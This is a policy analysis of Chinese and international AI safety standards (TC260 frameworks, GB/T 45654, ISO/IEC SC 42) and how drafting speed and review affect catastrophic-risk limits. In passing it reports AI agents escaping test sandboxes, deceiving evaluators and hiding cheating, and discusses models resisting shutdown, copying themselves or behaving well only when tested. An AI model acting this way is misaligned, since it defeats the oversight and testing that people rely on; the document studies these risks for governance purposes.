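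The principles also changed between versions. Version 1.0 promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival. TC260 now calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. That is a step forward, but TC260 presumably doesn't think such norms exist yet, since it is calling for research into them.

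Version 3.0 has a three-page appendix on grading risks and a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. The framework is guidance, not law, so even a precise threshold there would be only advice. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng argues that the balance between safety and innovation should not be fixed, and that safety measures should depend on the risks people identify as they go. This approach suits ordinary product risks, where a regulator can learn from small failures, but it fits badly with a catastrophic-risk limit, because somebody sets that limit at a fixed point before the failure happens.

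### Grades without a stopping point

The framework's grading system could still become a limit if the top grade required a developer to stop. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades that version 2.0 introduced: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on how intelligent the AI is, and where and how widely people use it. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors and calls for measures that match the grade.

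TC260 is turning the idea into a national standard. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write the standard, and it published a draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), developers and operators would first classify an application by its setting, task and capabilities. They would then grade each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. An appendix lists the risks under five headings: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition, and ethics. The strictest result sets the overall grade, so one extraordinarily serious risk determines the grade even if the application is otherwise harmless.

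That last rule is a good one for catastrophic risk, but much depends on how the drafters combine likelihood and harm. An application might have a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year there would be none. An assessor who looks mainly at likelihood might give this application a lower grade than a shopping assistant that often misquotes prices. Nobody has good data on such probabilities, so a company could pick an estimate that suits it.

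China Briefing describes a method for grading AI applications and mentions no ban on releasing one that gets the worst grade. The draft therefore only asks developers to follow a process, and doing so will be voluntary because the final text will be a recommended standard. A model that a laboratory is still testing is arguably not an application yet, so the draft might not call for the developer to grade it until after the most dangerous tests.

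The standard won't arrive quickly either. The comment period probably ended on 13 September 2026, after the usual 60 days. China Briefing gives the year as 2027, which is probably a misprint, though it also calls the 14-month window unusually long. If the draft then moves at the same pace as GB/T 45654, SAC will publish it around June 2027 and it will take effect around December, 27 months after version 2.0 introduced the grades. If TC260 keeps to its yearly schedule, version 4.0 will have come out three months earlier.

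Grades also need to be based on tests. Wang Zhiwei works at a CAC data and technology centre that, according to TC260, helped to write version 3.0. Wang told state television that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting institutions, said that testers would keep adjusting what they test as the technology changes. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. This is a sensible way to keep tests current, but it doesn't define how bad a result would have to be to block a release.

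### The published standards

GB/T 45654-2025 is the most important national standard already in effect among the Chinese documents discussed here. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to the Standardization Administration of China. The standard covers training data, model safety and the provider's safety measures, and its appendix lists risks in training data and generated content.

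TC260 can write exact limits that a regulator can check. TC260-003, the basis for the standard, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The committee could have written a similar rule for biological weapons, with questions from specialists and a score that blocks release, although such a test would be much harder to design.

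CSET, which translated GB/T 45654 into English, doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. If rules on content are hard to enforce, even though the state has strong motives and years of practice, a limit that kept a company's best model off the market would be even harder to enforce.

SC 42's standards contain no such limit either. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run a process for managing AI risks but lets the organisation set the criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on managing those risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, comes closest to addressing loss of control. It covers how a person can observe an AI system's state and take control from it, and how to check that this works. But it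 treats control as an engineering property and doesn't bar anyone from building a system that would resist human control.

| Document | Treatment of catastrophic risk | Limit, process duty or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | Weapons, cyberattacks and future loss of control | Neither; advice, with a registration threshold but no number |
| Framework 2.0 | Adds sudden leaps in intelligence, risk grades and circuit breakers | Neither; advice |
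| Framework 3.0 | Adds resistance to shutdown, breakouts and attacks that agents start themselves | No limit in its principles or risk descriptions; advice |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Concentrates on training data and generated content | Limits on content |
| Draft grading standard | Grades risks by likelihood and harm | Process duty, if a firm adopts it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Leaves the criteria to each organisation | Process duty, if a firm adopts it |
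| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | General methods for assessing risks and impacts | Neither; advice |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | How people can keep or regain control of a system | Neither; a technical framework |

Sheehan and Singer think China will turn the framework into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would turn similar guidance into rules. The first year partly supports this prediction. TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months, and by October 2025 China had finalised some of them, on labelling AI-generated content. The same framework included catastrophic risk, but China has made no comparable rule on it. Political priorities explain this better than drafting speed does. Sheehan and Singer say control over politically sensitive content is the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and labelling is also technically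 easy.

Other governments have left the same gap. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in AI regulation. It also lists missing controls on training and on AI companies' internal use of their own models. A country that writes standards more slowly than China could still be the first to set a catastrophic-risk limit, because no country is far ahead so far.

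### How quickly the documents followed the events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its hacking ability had improved sharply. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its improvement in finding them was less clear.

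That same month, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met in London and signed a warning about AI-driven attacks. They wrote that if trends continued, groups with limited technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year (清华大学智能产业研究院, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026, a Tsinghua University news item).

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an article from the local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电, describes how the AI got past its isolation, deceived the evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating. In August, Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, bypassed a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) reports that laboratories quickly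 tightened their containment afterwards, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do.

China issued or announced at least five relevant documents over these months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Issuer | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC and two other agencies | Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents |
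| 10 June | Safety guide for assistant agents | Xinhua's website, a state research academy and others | Five levels of protection, with methods for assessing them |
| 27 June | Plan for a mandatory agent standard | SAC | 18 months to write the rules |
| 13 July | Plan for a safety benchmark | A research centre led by MIIT | Tests for 31 risks |
| 14 September | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Describes breakouts and attacks that agents start themselves |

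Most of these documents probably weren't responses to Mythos or the breakouts, even though the first came only a month after Mythos. A Cyberspace Administration of China *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT as joint issuers, and three agencies rarely agree on a text in four weeks. They had most likely begun earlier, as ordinary companies started to use agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, The Straits Times reports, and they reserve the final decision over an agent's actions for its user. But a user can't exercise that right over an agent that has escaped from a laboratory test.

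The June guide is more concrete. According to Xinhua, it requires sandbox isolation for agents, human review of dangerous operations and human approval of financial transactions, and it includes penetration tests. Its five levels measure how well an agent withstands attack, up to persistent attacks by advanced hackers. An agent could reach the top level and still be very good at attacking others. The guide isn't a TC260 document, and Xinhua has a commercial interest in it, because the guide recommends building agents on authoritative knowledge sources like those Xinhua supplies.

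SAC ordered the mandatory agent standard before the July breakout, so the order can't have been a response to it. The drafters can still use what they learn from the breakout, which is an advantage of having a project open when something goes wrong.

MIIT's benchmark was at an even earlier stage. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the research centre was still recruiting companies and experts to build it, arguing that existing frameworks couldn't meet complex governance needs. The plan covers six areas, which are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It also sorts 31 risks into five categories, as TC260-003 does, so the new benchmark may well reuse that list. The benchmark would test whether users can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, which matters for misuse, but none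 of the six areas is about hacking ability or escape from a test.

Framework 3.0 is the clearest case of an update that reflected recent events. It came out about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it describes models that exploited flaws in their test environments and intruded into real systems. Few standards bodies could match that speed. But an independent United Nations scientific panel published a brief on the same incident on 21 September, a week after the framework. An international body can evidently describe a new danger about as quickly as TC260 can, if countries don't have to vote on a rule.

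A description also doesn't end the response lag, which lasts until a rule is in force. The agent standard is the rule most likely to end it, and SAC expects the text in late December 2027. That is 20 months after Mythos and 17 months after the breakout, and any transition period would add to the lag. The scientists in London expected less skilled groups to have some state-level hacking tools by April 2027, eight months before the drafters' deadline.

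China's security officials may not see a limit on Chinese models as the answer to Mythos. The day before Framework 3.0 came out, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese limit wouldn't apply to those models, so stronger defences make more sense against them. But Kimi K3's escape shows that some of the danger comes from Chinese laboratories, where a limit would apply.

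In June 2026, before the breakouts, SC 42 was already developing guidance on generative AI risks, a project on what AI incident reports should include, and a standard on benchmarks and red teaming. It could add lessons from the breakouts to any of them. If on 1 August 2026 it had approved a new project on containing models during testing, and allowed the same 36 months as for its generative AI amendments, publication would have been due in August 2029.

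### How long a published text can stand

National and international standards can stay unchanged for much longer than the framework. China usually reviews a national standard within five years, and ISO has long used the same maximum for International Standards. In an ISO review, member countries vote on whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

The 2026 ISO/IEC rulebook provides for a review process and for "stability dates", which IEC has used to tell readers how long a document should stay unchanged. A threshold for dangerous AI capabilities shouldn't come with such a promise, although a factory that buys machines to fit a standard will welcome one.

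If the countries decide after a review to revise a standard, the committee starts a new project, and the old text stays in place until that project ends. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. If SC 42 waited five years to review it and then took as long to revise it as it did to write the first edition, the new edition would appear in April 2032.

A committee can amend a standard before its five-year review, though. SC 42 began its first generative AI amendment to the vocabulary standard 15 months after publishing it. China can also amend a standard early. Five years is therefore closer to a worst case than to the expected wait, especially for a subject that changes as quickly as AI.

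### How far capability can outrun a text

A simple formula gives an idea of how outdated a threshold could become. Suppose drafters base a text on what AI can do when they start work, and that capability doubles every d months. The response lag, L, is the time they need to get a new text into force. The revision interval, R, is the time that passes before they start on the next one. Just before its replacement arrives, the old text is L + R months behind, and capability has grown by a factor of

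2^((L + R)/d)

The calculation needs a doubling time, which I take from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend may have sped up in 2024, and the early-2025 estimate is old for this field, so the table also includes a doubling time of four months.

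For the framework, L is two months, the time from the July breakout to version 3.0. This is generous because it treats guidance as a rule in force. For a GB/T, L is 29 months, the time GB/T 45654 took from first drafting to taking effect. For an International Standard, L is 40 months, the time ISO/IEC 42001 took.

| Text | L | R | Growth if d is 7 months | Growth if d is 4 months | Growth if d is 7 months and a new version starts every year |
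|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly framework | 2 months | 12 months | 4 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| GB/T | 29 months | 60 months | About 6,700 times | About 5 million times | About 58 times |
| International Standard | 40 months | 60 months | About 20,000 times | About 34 million times | About 170 times |

With a seven-month doubling time, a framework written when models could handle one-hour tasks would have to last until they could handle four-hour tasks. A GB/T written at the same time would have to last until they could handle 6,700-hour tasks, or more than three years of full-time work. A capability threshold in a standard reviewed every five years would therefore be useless long before the review. The larger numbers illustrate the problem but aren't predictions, since no one knows whether a trend in software tasks will continue for another seven or eight years.

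The revision interval matters more than the speed of drafting. If China and ISO/IEC both waited five years to start a new version of a standard, China's 11-month advantage would reduce the growth by a factor of about three. Starting a new version every year would reduce it by a factor of more than 100 for either of them. A committee that could write a standard overnight but revised it only every five years would fall behind by a factor of 380, which is worse than SC 42 would do at its present drafting speed if it started a new version every year.

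Yearly revision would burden SC 42 heavily, because it would have three or four versions in progress at once. But the formula overstates how outdated a slow committee's numbers become, because it assumes that drafters never update a number once they have started. They can change an ISO/IEC text until about 24 weeks before publication. If SC 42 published a threshold every year and updated it until that deadline, capability would grow about sixfold before the next version, compared with fourfold for TC260's framework. An international committee could therefore keep a threshold fairly current without drafting any faster, although its members would have to agree on a new number every year.

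### Why the formula can mislead

Danger doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. For most kinds of work, even a fourfold increase could be harmless. In a few areas, a small improvement could be catastrophic, such as one that makes a model just good enough to guide an untrained person through the last difficult step in making a virus.

Progress also comes in jumps. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, then under the slower estimate, capability jumped by a full doubling at once. A document updated yearly could be nearly current in March and badly outdated in April. Average doubling times and average response lags don't show these jumps.

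The formula also applies only to texts that contain a number capability can overtake. The framework's warning about non-experts and weapons of mass destruction is as current in 2026 as it was in 2024, because it describes a harm rather than a test score. Limits that describe an outcome also go out of date slowly. A regulator could require developers to test a model's hacking skills only on machines with no connection to an outside network. That rule would have covered the exercise from which OpenAI's agents escaped, and it would contain no number to update when the next model is better at hacking.

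## What fast drafting costs in the quality of review

A committee that publishes within months gives outsiders less time to catch its mistakes. How much that matters depends on the quality of the review. Four parts of it can be checked: who could comment, how long they had, whether the drafters answered comments publicly, and how many errors they had to correct after publication. The length of the text also matters, because longer drafts take more time to review.

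The 14-day consultation on TC260-003 looks better when the draft's length is taken into account. TC260's October 2023 draft runs to about 14 pages in English, so readers had about a day per page. The draft national standard of May 2024 was 16 pages long and was open for comment for 60 days, or nearly four days per page.

Joining the drafters was harder than commenting. On 4 March 2024, TC260 invited organisations to help write the national standard, and it stopped taking applications on 8 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Call for Participation in Standard Compilation for Generative AI Services*. Applicants had to be able to complete assigned tasks, attend meetings on time and contribute technical proposals. Four days may be enough for a large company that already follows TC260's work, but a university laboratory would struggle to get management approval in that time.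 The group still grew, from the 35 organisations named in TC260-003 to 41 in the final standard. DeepSeek, Lenovo and the phone maker Oppo were among the new members, and neither list includes a foreign company.

It is harder to see how the Chinese drafters dealt with the comments. In ISO and IEC, the secretariat has to send members a response to each comment. Comparing the Chinese versions shows what changed, but not who asked for a change or why TC260 agreed. Geopolitechs attributes the largest change to industry pressure, which is a plausible interpretation but not TC260's own explanation.

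Readers also need the finished text to report errors in it. CSET (2025) criticises China's standards body for often withholding the full text of new generative AI standards for months, and calls this a step backward in transparency. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks after the national standard on training data took effect, CSET still hadn't seen a public copy. The news service MLex did host a Chinese text of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), apparently from May, but companies shouldn't have to rely on a news service to learn what a standard requires.

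### Four versions of the generative AI requirements

The requirements for generative AI services appeared in four versions over 18 months, so readers can trace individual rules from one version to the next.

| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft national standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building on another company's model | Only models on file with the regulator, even for research and development | Only models on file, for services | No such rule | No such rule |
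| Users who keep entering prohibited content | No suspension rule | Suspension or a similar measure after three inputs in a row or five in a day | Provider chooses the numbers and announces the rule | Same as May 2024 |
| Factual errors in answers | Not allowed | Provider must work to reduce them | Same as February 2024 | Same as February 2024 |
| Supply chain for chips and software | No such rule | Provider must assess it | Provider must assess it | No such rule |
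| AI that deceives people or copies itself, and help with biological or chemical weapons | Not in the general provisions | Provider must exercise caution and pay attention to the risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The draft clearly improved in some ways after the first consultation. The October version banned any errors in generated content, a requirement no chatbot could meet. The February version asked providers to use technical measures to reduce errors. TC260 also dropped a requirement to cap how often and how long children could talk to a chatbot each day, leaving guardians to set limits. Either two weeks of comments were enough to expose these problems, or the drafters noticed them on their own.

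However, TC260 added three provisions after the consultation had closed: the suspension rule, the assessment of the chip supply chain, and the sentence on deception, self-copying and weapons. The public first saw them in the finished document. The sentence and the numbers in the suspension rule were gone by May 2024, and the chip assessment was gone by the final version.

TC260 abandoned the rule on other companies' models just as quickly, even though it had been in the October draft, where anyone could object to it. The lack of outside comment therefore may not explain why the other provisions didn't last, since a comment period helps only if the drafters act on the comments.

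### A mistake or a cheap trial

TC260 kept the rule on other companies' models in February 2024 and left it out of the draft national standard twelve weeks later. Critics of fast drafting can call this an avoidable mistake. Chinese start-ups were already building on foreign open models, and a longer discussion would probably have shown how much the rule would hurt them. Supporters can reply that the problem became clear within weeks, before the rule became part of a national standard.

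On 28 April 2024, TC260 invited companies to try out the national standard and its two companion standards on data, according to SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*. The companies were to assess themselves, with training and advice from a technical support group. SESEC expected the trials to reveal practical problems that later revisions could fix.

These trials can't explain why the rule on other companies' models disappeared. TC260 presented the main changes to the draft at the same meeting where it asked companies to join the trials, and the drafters finished the consultation text on 14 May. Experience with TC260-003, published ten weeks before that date, may have played a part, and lobbying may have too.

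The trials may have had more influence on the final version. In May 2024 the appendix on assessment was four pages long in translation and covered training data, generated content and refusals. By April 2025 it was 25 pages long and gave a method, an expected result and a way to judge compliance for almost every requirement. For example, to test the requirement to keep records for data that a company collects itself, an assessor checks at least 1,000 items for timestamps and sources. People tend to add this kind of detail after trying to use a text and getting stuck.

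How much the trial burdened companies depends on how quickly they got relief. The new national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, 20 months after TC260-003 came out. A start-up that wanted to use Llama 3 knew by May 2024 that the rule on other companies' models was on its way out. But unless regulators waived the rule before the new standard took effect, the start-up had no new text in force to show its local CAC office. TC260 could have issued a corrected version of its own document much sooner, and a fast procedure limits the harm from mistakes only if the committee also uses it to correct them.

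The suspension rule had a different problem. It relied on software that detects prohibited inputs, and such software makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages, and the errors are independent, a person who sends 100 innocent messages in a day has about a 0.3% chance of reaching five flags. A service with ten million such users would have to act against roughly 34,000 innocent people every day. If the software wrongly flagged 2%, the number would be about 500,000. Someone with bad intentions, however, could avoid suspension by stopping after four attempts and continuing the next day.

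The revised rule avoids this, but a provider can now comply by announcing that it will suspend users after 1,000 prohibited inputs. The assessment method in the final standard checks that a provider has published a rule with a threshold, but not whether the threshold is sensible. A limit set by TC260 has become a management requirement. A limit on dangerous capabilities could easily be changed in the same way, because letting each company choose its own number is an easy way to end an argument about what the number should be.

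The longer review weakened some requirements but strengthened others. The Standardization Administration of China's May 2024 draft had moved the test scores into an appendix labelled as reference material. The final version returned one of them to the main text, requiring at least 90% of sampled output to be free of the 31 listed risks. It also requires regular checks for back doors in a model. A new section on models that run on a user's own device requires the device to screen what the model generates and keep safety logs that it can upload or export. This section may have resulted from Lenovo and Oppo joining the drafters, since both make such devices.

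The national standard is weaker on accountability than TC260-003. If a company carried out its own assessment, TC260-003 required at least three senior people to sign it: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legality. Neither version of the national standard has this rule, though a regulator could still ask for signatures when a company files.

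CSET's doubts about enforcement also matter for judging whether the trial worked. A company that ignores a rule has no reason to report that the rule doesn't work, so a lack of complaints could mean either that the text is good or that nobody has tried to follow it.

### How the warning about catastrophic risk disappeared

For catastrophic risk, the most important change is that the slower and more thorough national standard lost the sentence on deception, self-copying and weapons.

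The sentence about AI that might copy itself was most likely cut because it was hard to test. The Standardization Administration of China has assessors pass or fail each group of requirements, and it is hard to see how they would judge whether a company had "exercised caution" toward such AI. TC260 may also have preferred to cover the subject in its safety framework, the first version of which it released four months after the draft national standard, with far more detail on the same dangers.

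Cutting the sentence lost little protection, because a provider could satisfy it by doing almost nothing. But the drafters could have turned the vague warning into a test, for instance by requiring providers to check whether a model copies itself to another computer when it has the chance, and to report the result. They had 11 months between the draft and the final version, and help from DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and dozens of others, but they used the time to write detailed tests for subjects the text already covered. More time for review made the standard more precise but narrowed the range of risks it covered.

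### The fast track for Office Open XML

The best-known dispute over hasty review in ISO and IEC concerns Office Open XML, the file format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Microsoft developed it and took it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard in December 2006. Ecma then submitted it to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, under a fast-track procedure for finished texts written outside the committee.

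The text was about 6,000 pages long. National bodies had 30 days to point out contradictions with other standards, then five months to study the text and vote. To read all of it during the voting period, a national body had to get through about 40 pages of technical specification a day, including weekends.

The draft failed in September 2007, when 53% of the committee's participating members that voted approved it, short of the two thirds required. Countries had sent in 3,500 comments, which the organisers reduced to just over 1,000 separate issues by removing duplicates, according to ISO (2008). Ecma responded to each issue, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle them all. With eight hours of discussion a day, they would have had a little over two minutes per issue.

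The delegates discussed only some of Ecma's 1,027 responses, 67 by the count in South Africa's appeal (collected in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals*, 2008). They decided on the rest by voting without discussion, a method that 29 delegations supported and none opposed. Experts from several countries had spent hours outside the main sessions working out fixes for responses they considered wrong, and South Africa complained that the meeting ignored their work. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that the meeting had discussed every issue that a country had named as a priority.

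National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough of them did. Approval among participating members rose to 75%, and only 14% of all votes were negative. But they voted without a complete revised text. They had the original draft and a list of agreed changes, and had to work out for themselves how the result would read. In response to appeals on this point, the heads of ISO and IEC acknowledged this but called it irrelevant, because the rules didn't require a final text at that stage.

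Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Venezuela argued that countries had been given far too much information in far too little time. South Africa objected to the growing use of JTC 1 to bypass consensus-building, and to the influence of large multinational companies over national bodies. The heads of ISO and IEC recommended rejecting all four appeals. In August 2008 the appeals failed to win enough support on the two organisations' technical boards, according to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). Six ISO members then publicly questioned whether ISO was still relevant, according to Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008).

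The published standard ran to 7,229 pages in four parts, according to Mackie's *ISO/IEC Publishes Office Open XML Standard* (2008). It is hard to tell how many errors the rush let through, though the damage to trust is easier to see. ISO (2008) lists at least one set of corrections to the 5,560-page first part and has since withdrawn that edition, but any text of this length will need corrections, and committees routinely replace old editions.

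By most of the measures, Office Open XML was reviewed better than TC260-003. National bodies from 104 countries could take part, they had ten times as long, and Ecma answered their comments in writing. The Office Open XML review caused much more anger because the text was hundreds of times longer, a commercial rival was already an ISO standard, and countries had been promised a real say. The fast track also saved less time than its name suggests. ISO and IEC published the standard 23 months after Ecma submitted the finished text, about as long as China took to draft and approve GB/T 45654.

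A catastrophic-risk limit would be much shorter than a file-format standard, so countries could read it in an afternoon. But the Geneva meeting is a useful warning, because even a short limit can attract more objections than a committee has time to discuss. If SC 42 adopted a threshold written by AI companies or safety institutes, all the disagreements the authors hadn't settled would reach the committee at once. The current ISO/IEC rules handle this better than the old ones, because a text that needs immediate changes can't stay on the adoption route.

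### Newer pressure to finish sooner

European standards bodies have also cut steps from their review. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, which are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, adopted exceptional measures because the work was late. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its main vote could be published without a separate final vote.

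Dropping the final vote means reviewers can't reject the final text, but they lose no chance to improve it, because that vote comes too late for technical changes. If the drafters change a requirement in response to comments after the main vote, countries that approved the earlier wording may first see the new wording in the published standard. The small drafting groups carry a different risk, because people who weren't chosen can look for problems only after the group has settled on a solution.

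ISO and IEC have used deadlines to put more pressure on committees. A July 2026 commentary on ISO27001security, by a long-standing member of SC 27, predicts that some standards will be less polished or mature because committees will run out of time to discuss comments. The deadlines could also reward countries that delay a project on purpose. But the author sees possible benefits too. Committees will have a reason to start with a fairly complete draft, which should prevent some vague and badly planned projects, and members will have to make their comments more specific. However, committees may produce fewer forward-looking standards, because they often can't say at the outset exactly what such a standard should contain.

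A standard on dangerous AI capabilities would be one of these. Nobody yet knows the best way to measure whether a model could escape human control, so an early draft would have gaps. Under a strict deadline, the committee might fill them with whatever its members could agree on quickly, such as a duty to keep records. The predictions about the deadlines come from one experienced participant, and they can't yet be checked against published standards.

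### What a slow review can miss

Slow international review has also failed badly. ISO and IEC included a method called Dual_EC_DRBG in ISO/IEC 18031, their 2005 standard on generating random numbers. Anyone who can predict the random numbers used in encryption can work out the secret keys. The standard went through the normal process of drafting, comments and national votes.

The method uses two fixed constants. In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret number linking the two. An attacker with that number and a small sample of output could predict all of the generator's later output, which would look random to everyone else. In 2013 press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness. The US standards agency NIST, which had also standardised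 the method, then advised people to stop using it and removed it from its own standard in 2014.

More time would not necessarily have helped, because one participant knew something important and had a reason to hide it. The reviewers could have done more by asking how the constants had been chosen, and refusing any without a good explanation, than by commenting for another year.

AI developers have a similar advantage over the people who review limits on their models. Suppose a company on a drafting group knows from internal tests that its model is good at finding software flaws but poor at writing the code to exploit them. It could propose a limit based only on writing such code. The limit would look reasonable and the company's model would pass, even though criminals could use the model to find flaws and write the exploit code themselves. Outsiders would not discover this in a comment period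 of either 14 days or five months unless they could test the model. Giving independent testers access would therefore improve the limit more than lengthening the comment period.

Still, outside experts found the weakness because they could study a published method. TC260's habit of publishing early has the same advantage, provided that the full text is public and experts outside the drafting group examine it.

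### Which errors a quick revision can repair

Hasty drafting can make a catastrophic-risk limit too strict, too loose or impossible to test. Some of these errors are much easier for a committee to correct than others.

When a limit is too strict, people notice quickly, because the company that can't release its model knows exactly which rule is responsible and has the money and contacts to complain. This seems to be roughly what happened with the rule on other companies' models. The harm can be serious, for instance if a limit meant to prevent biological weapons also keeps a useful model from people developing vaccines. But the company still has the model and can release it once the committee corrects the limit, so a quick revision repairs nearly all the damage except the lost time.

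Companies affected by a limit have no reason to complain if it is too loose, so evidence of the problem has to come from independent tests or an accident. Even then, revising the limit mainly helps with future releases. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy), nobody can get them all back.

Suppose five developers each publish a new model every three months. If a committee takes a year to notice and correct a loose limit, 20 models will come out under it. If it takes 29 months, as long as GB/T 45654 needed to take effect, 48 will. The faster committee does better, but one sufficiently dangerous model among the 20 would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

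Some limits fail because the test can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and sometimes the cause is just bad statistics. In the final Chinese standard, an assessor asks a model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and the model passes if it refuses at least 95%. A model that would refuse only 93% of such questions in the long run would pass a 300-question test by luck about one time in ten. A company free to repeat the test with new questions would have a better than even chance of passing within seven attempts. With 3,000 questions the same model would almost never pass, and a committee could make that correction in an afternoon.

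Other limits can't be tested yet because no one has a method. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a new edition of the standard can't fix the problem until researchers find a way to observe what the model does when it doesn't detect one. Fast drafting then lets the committee adopt the method soon after it is found.

These differences favour starting with a strict limit and loosening it as evidence comes in. A committee in a hurry could publish a cautious provisional limit, set a date for a fuller review, and let companies show that their models are safe enough for a higher limit. Some harmless models would then wait longer than necessary. Comments usually push towards looser limits, because the people with the strongest reason to comment are those whose products the limit blocks. To hear that a limit is too loose, the committee would have to seek out people with no product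 to sell, such as hospital security staff or scientists who work with dangerous viruses, and pay for their time.
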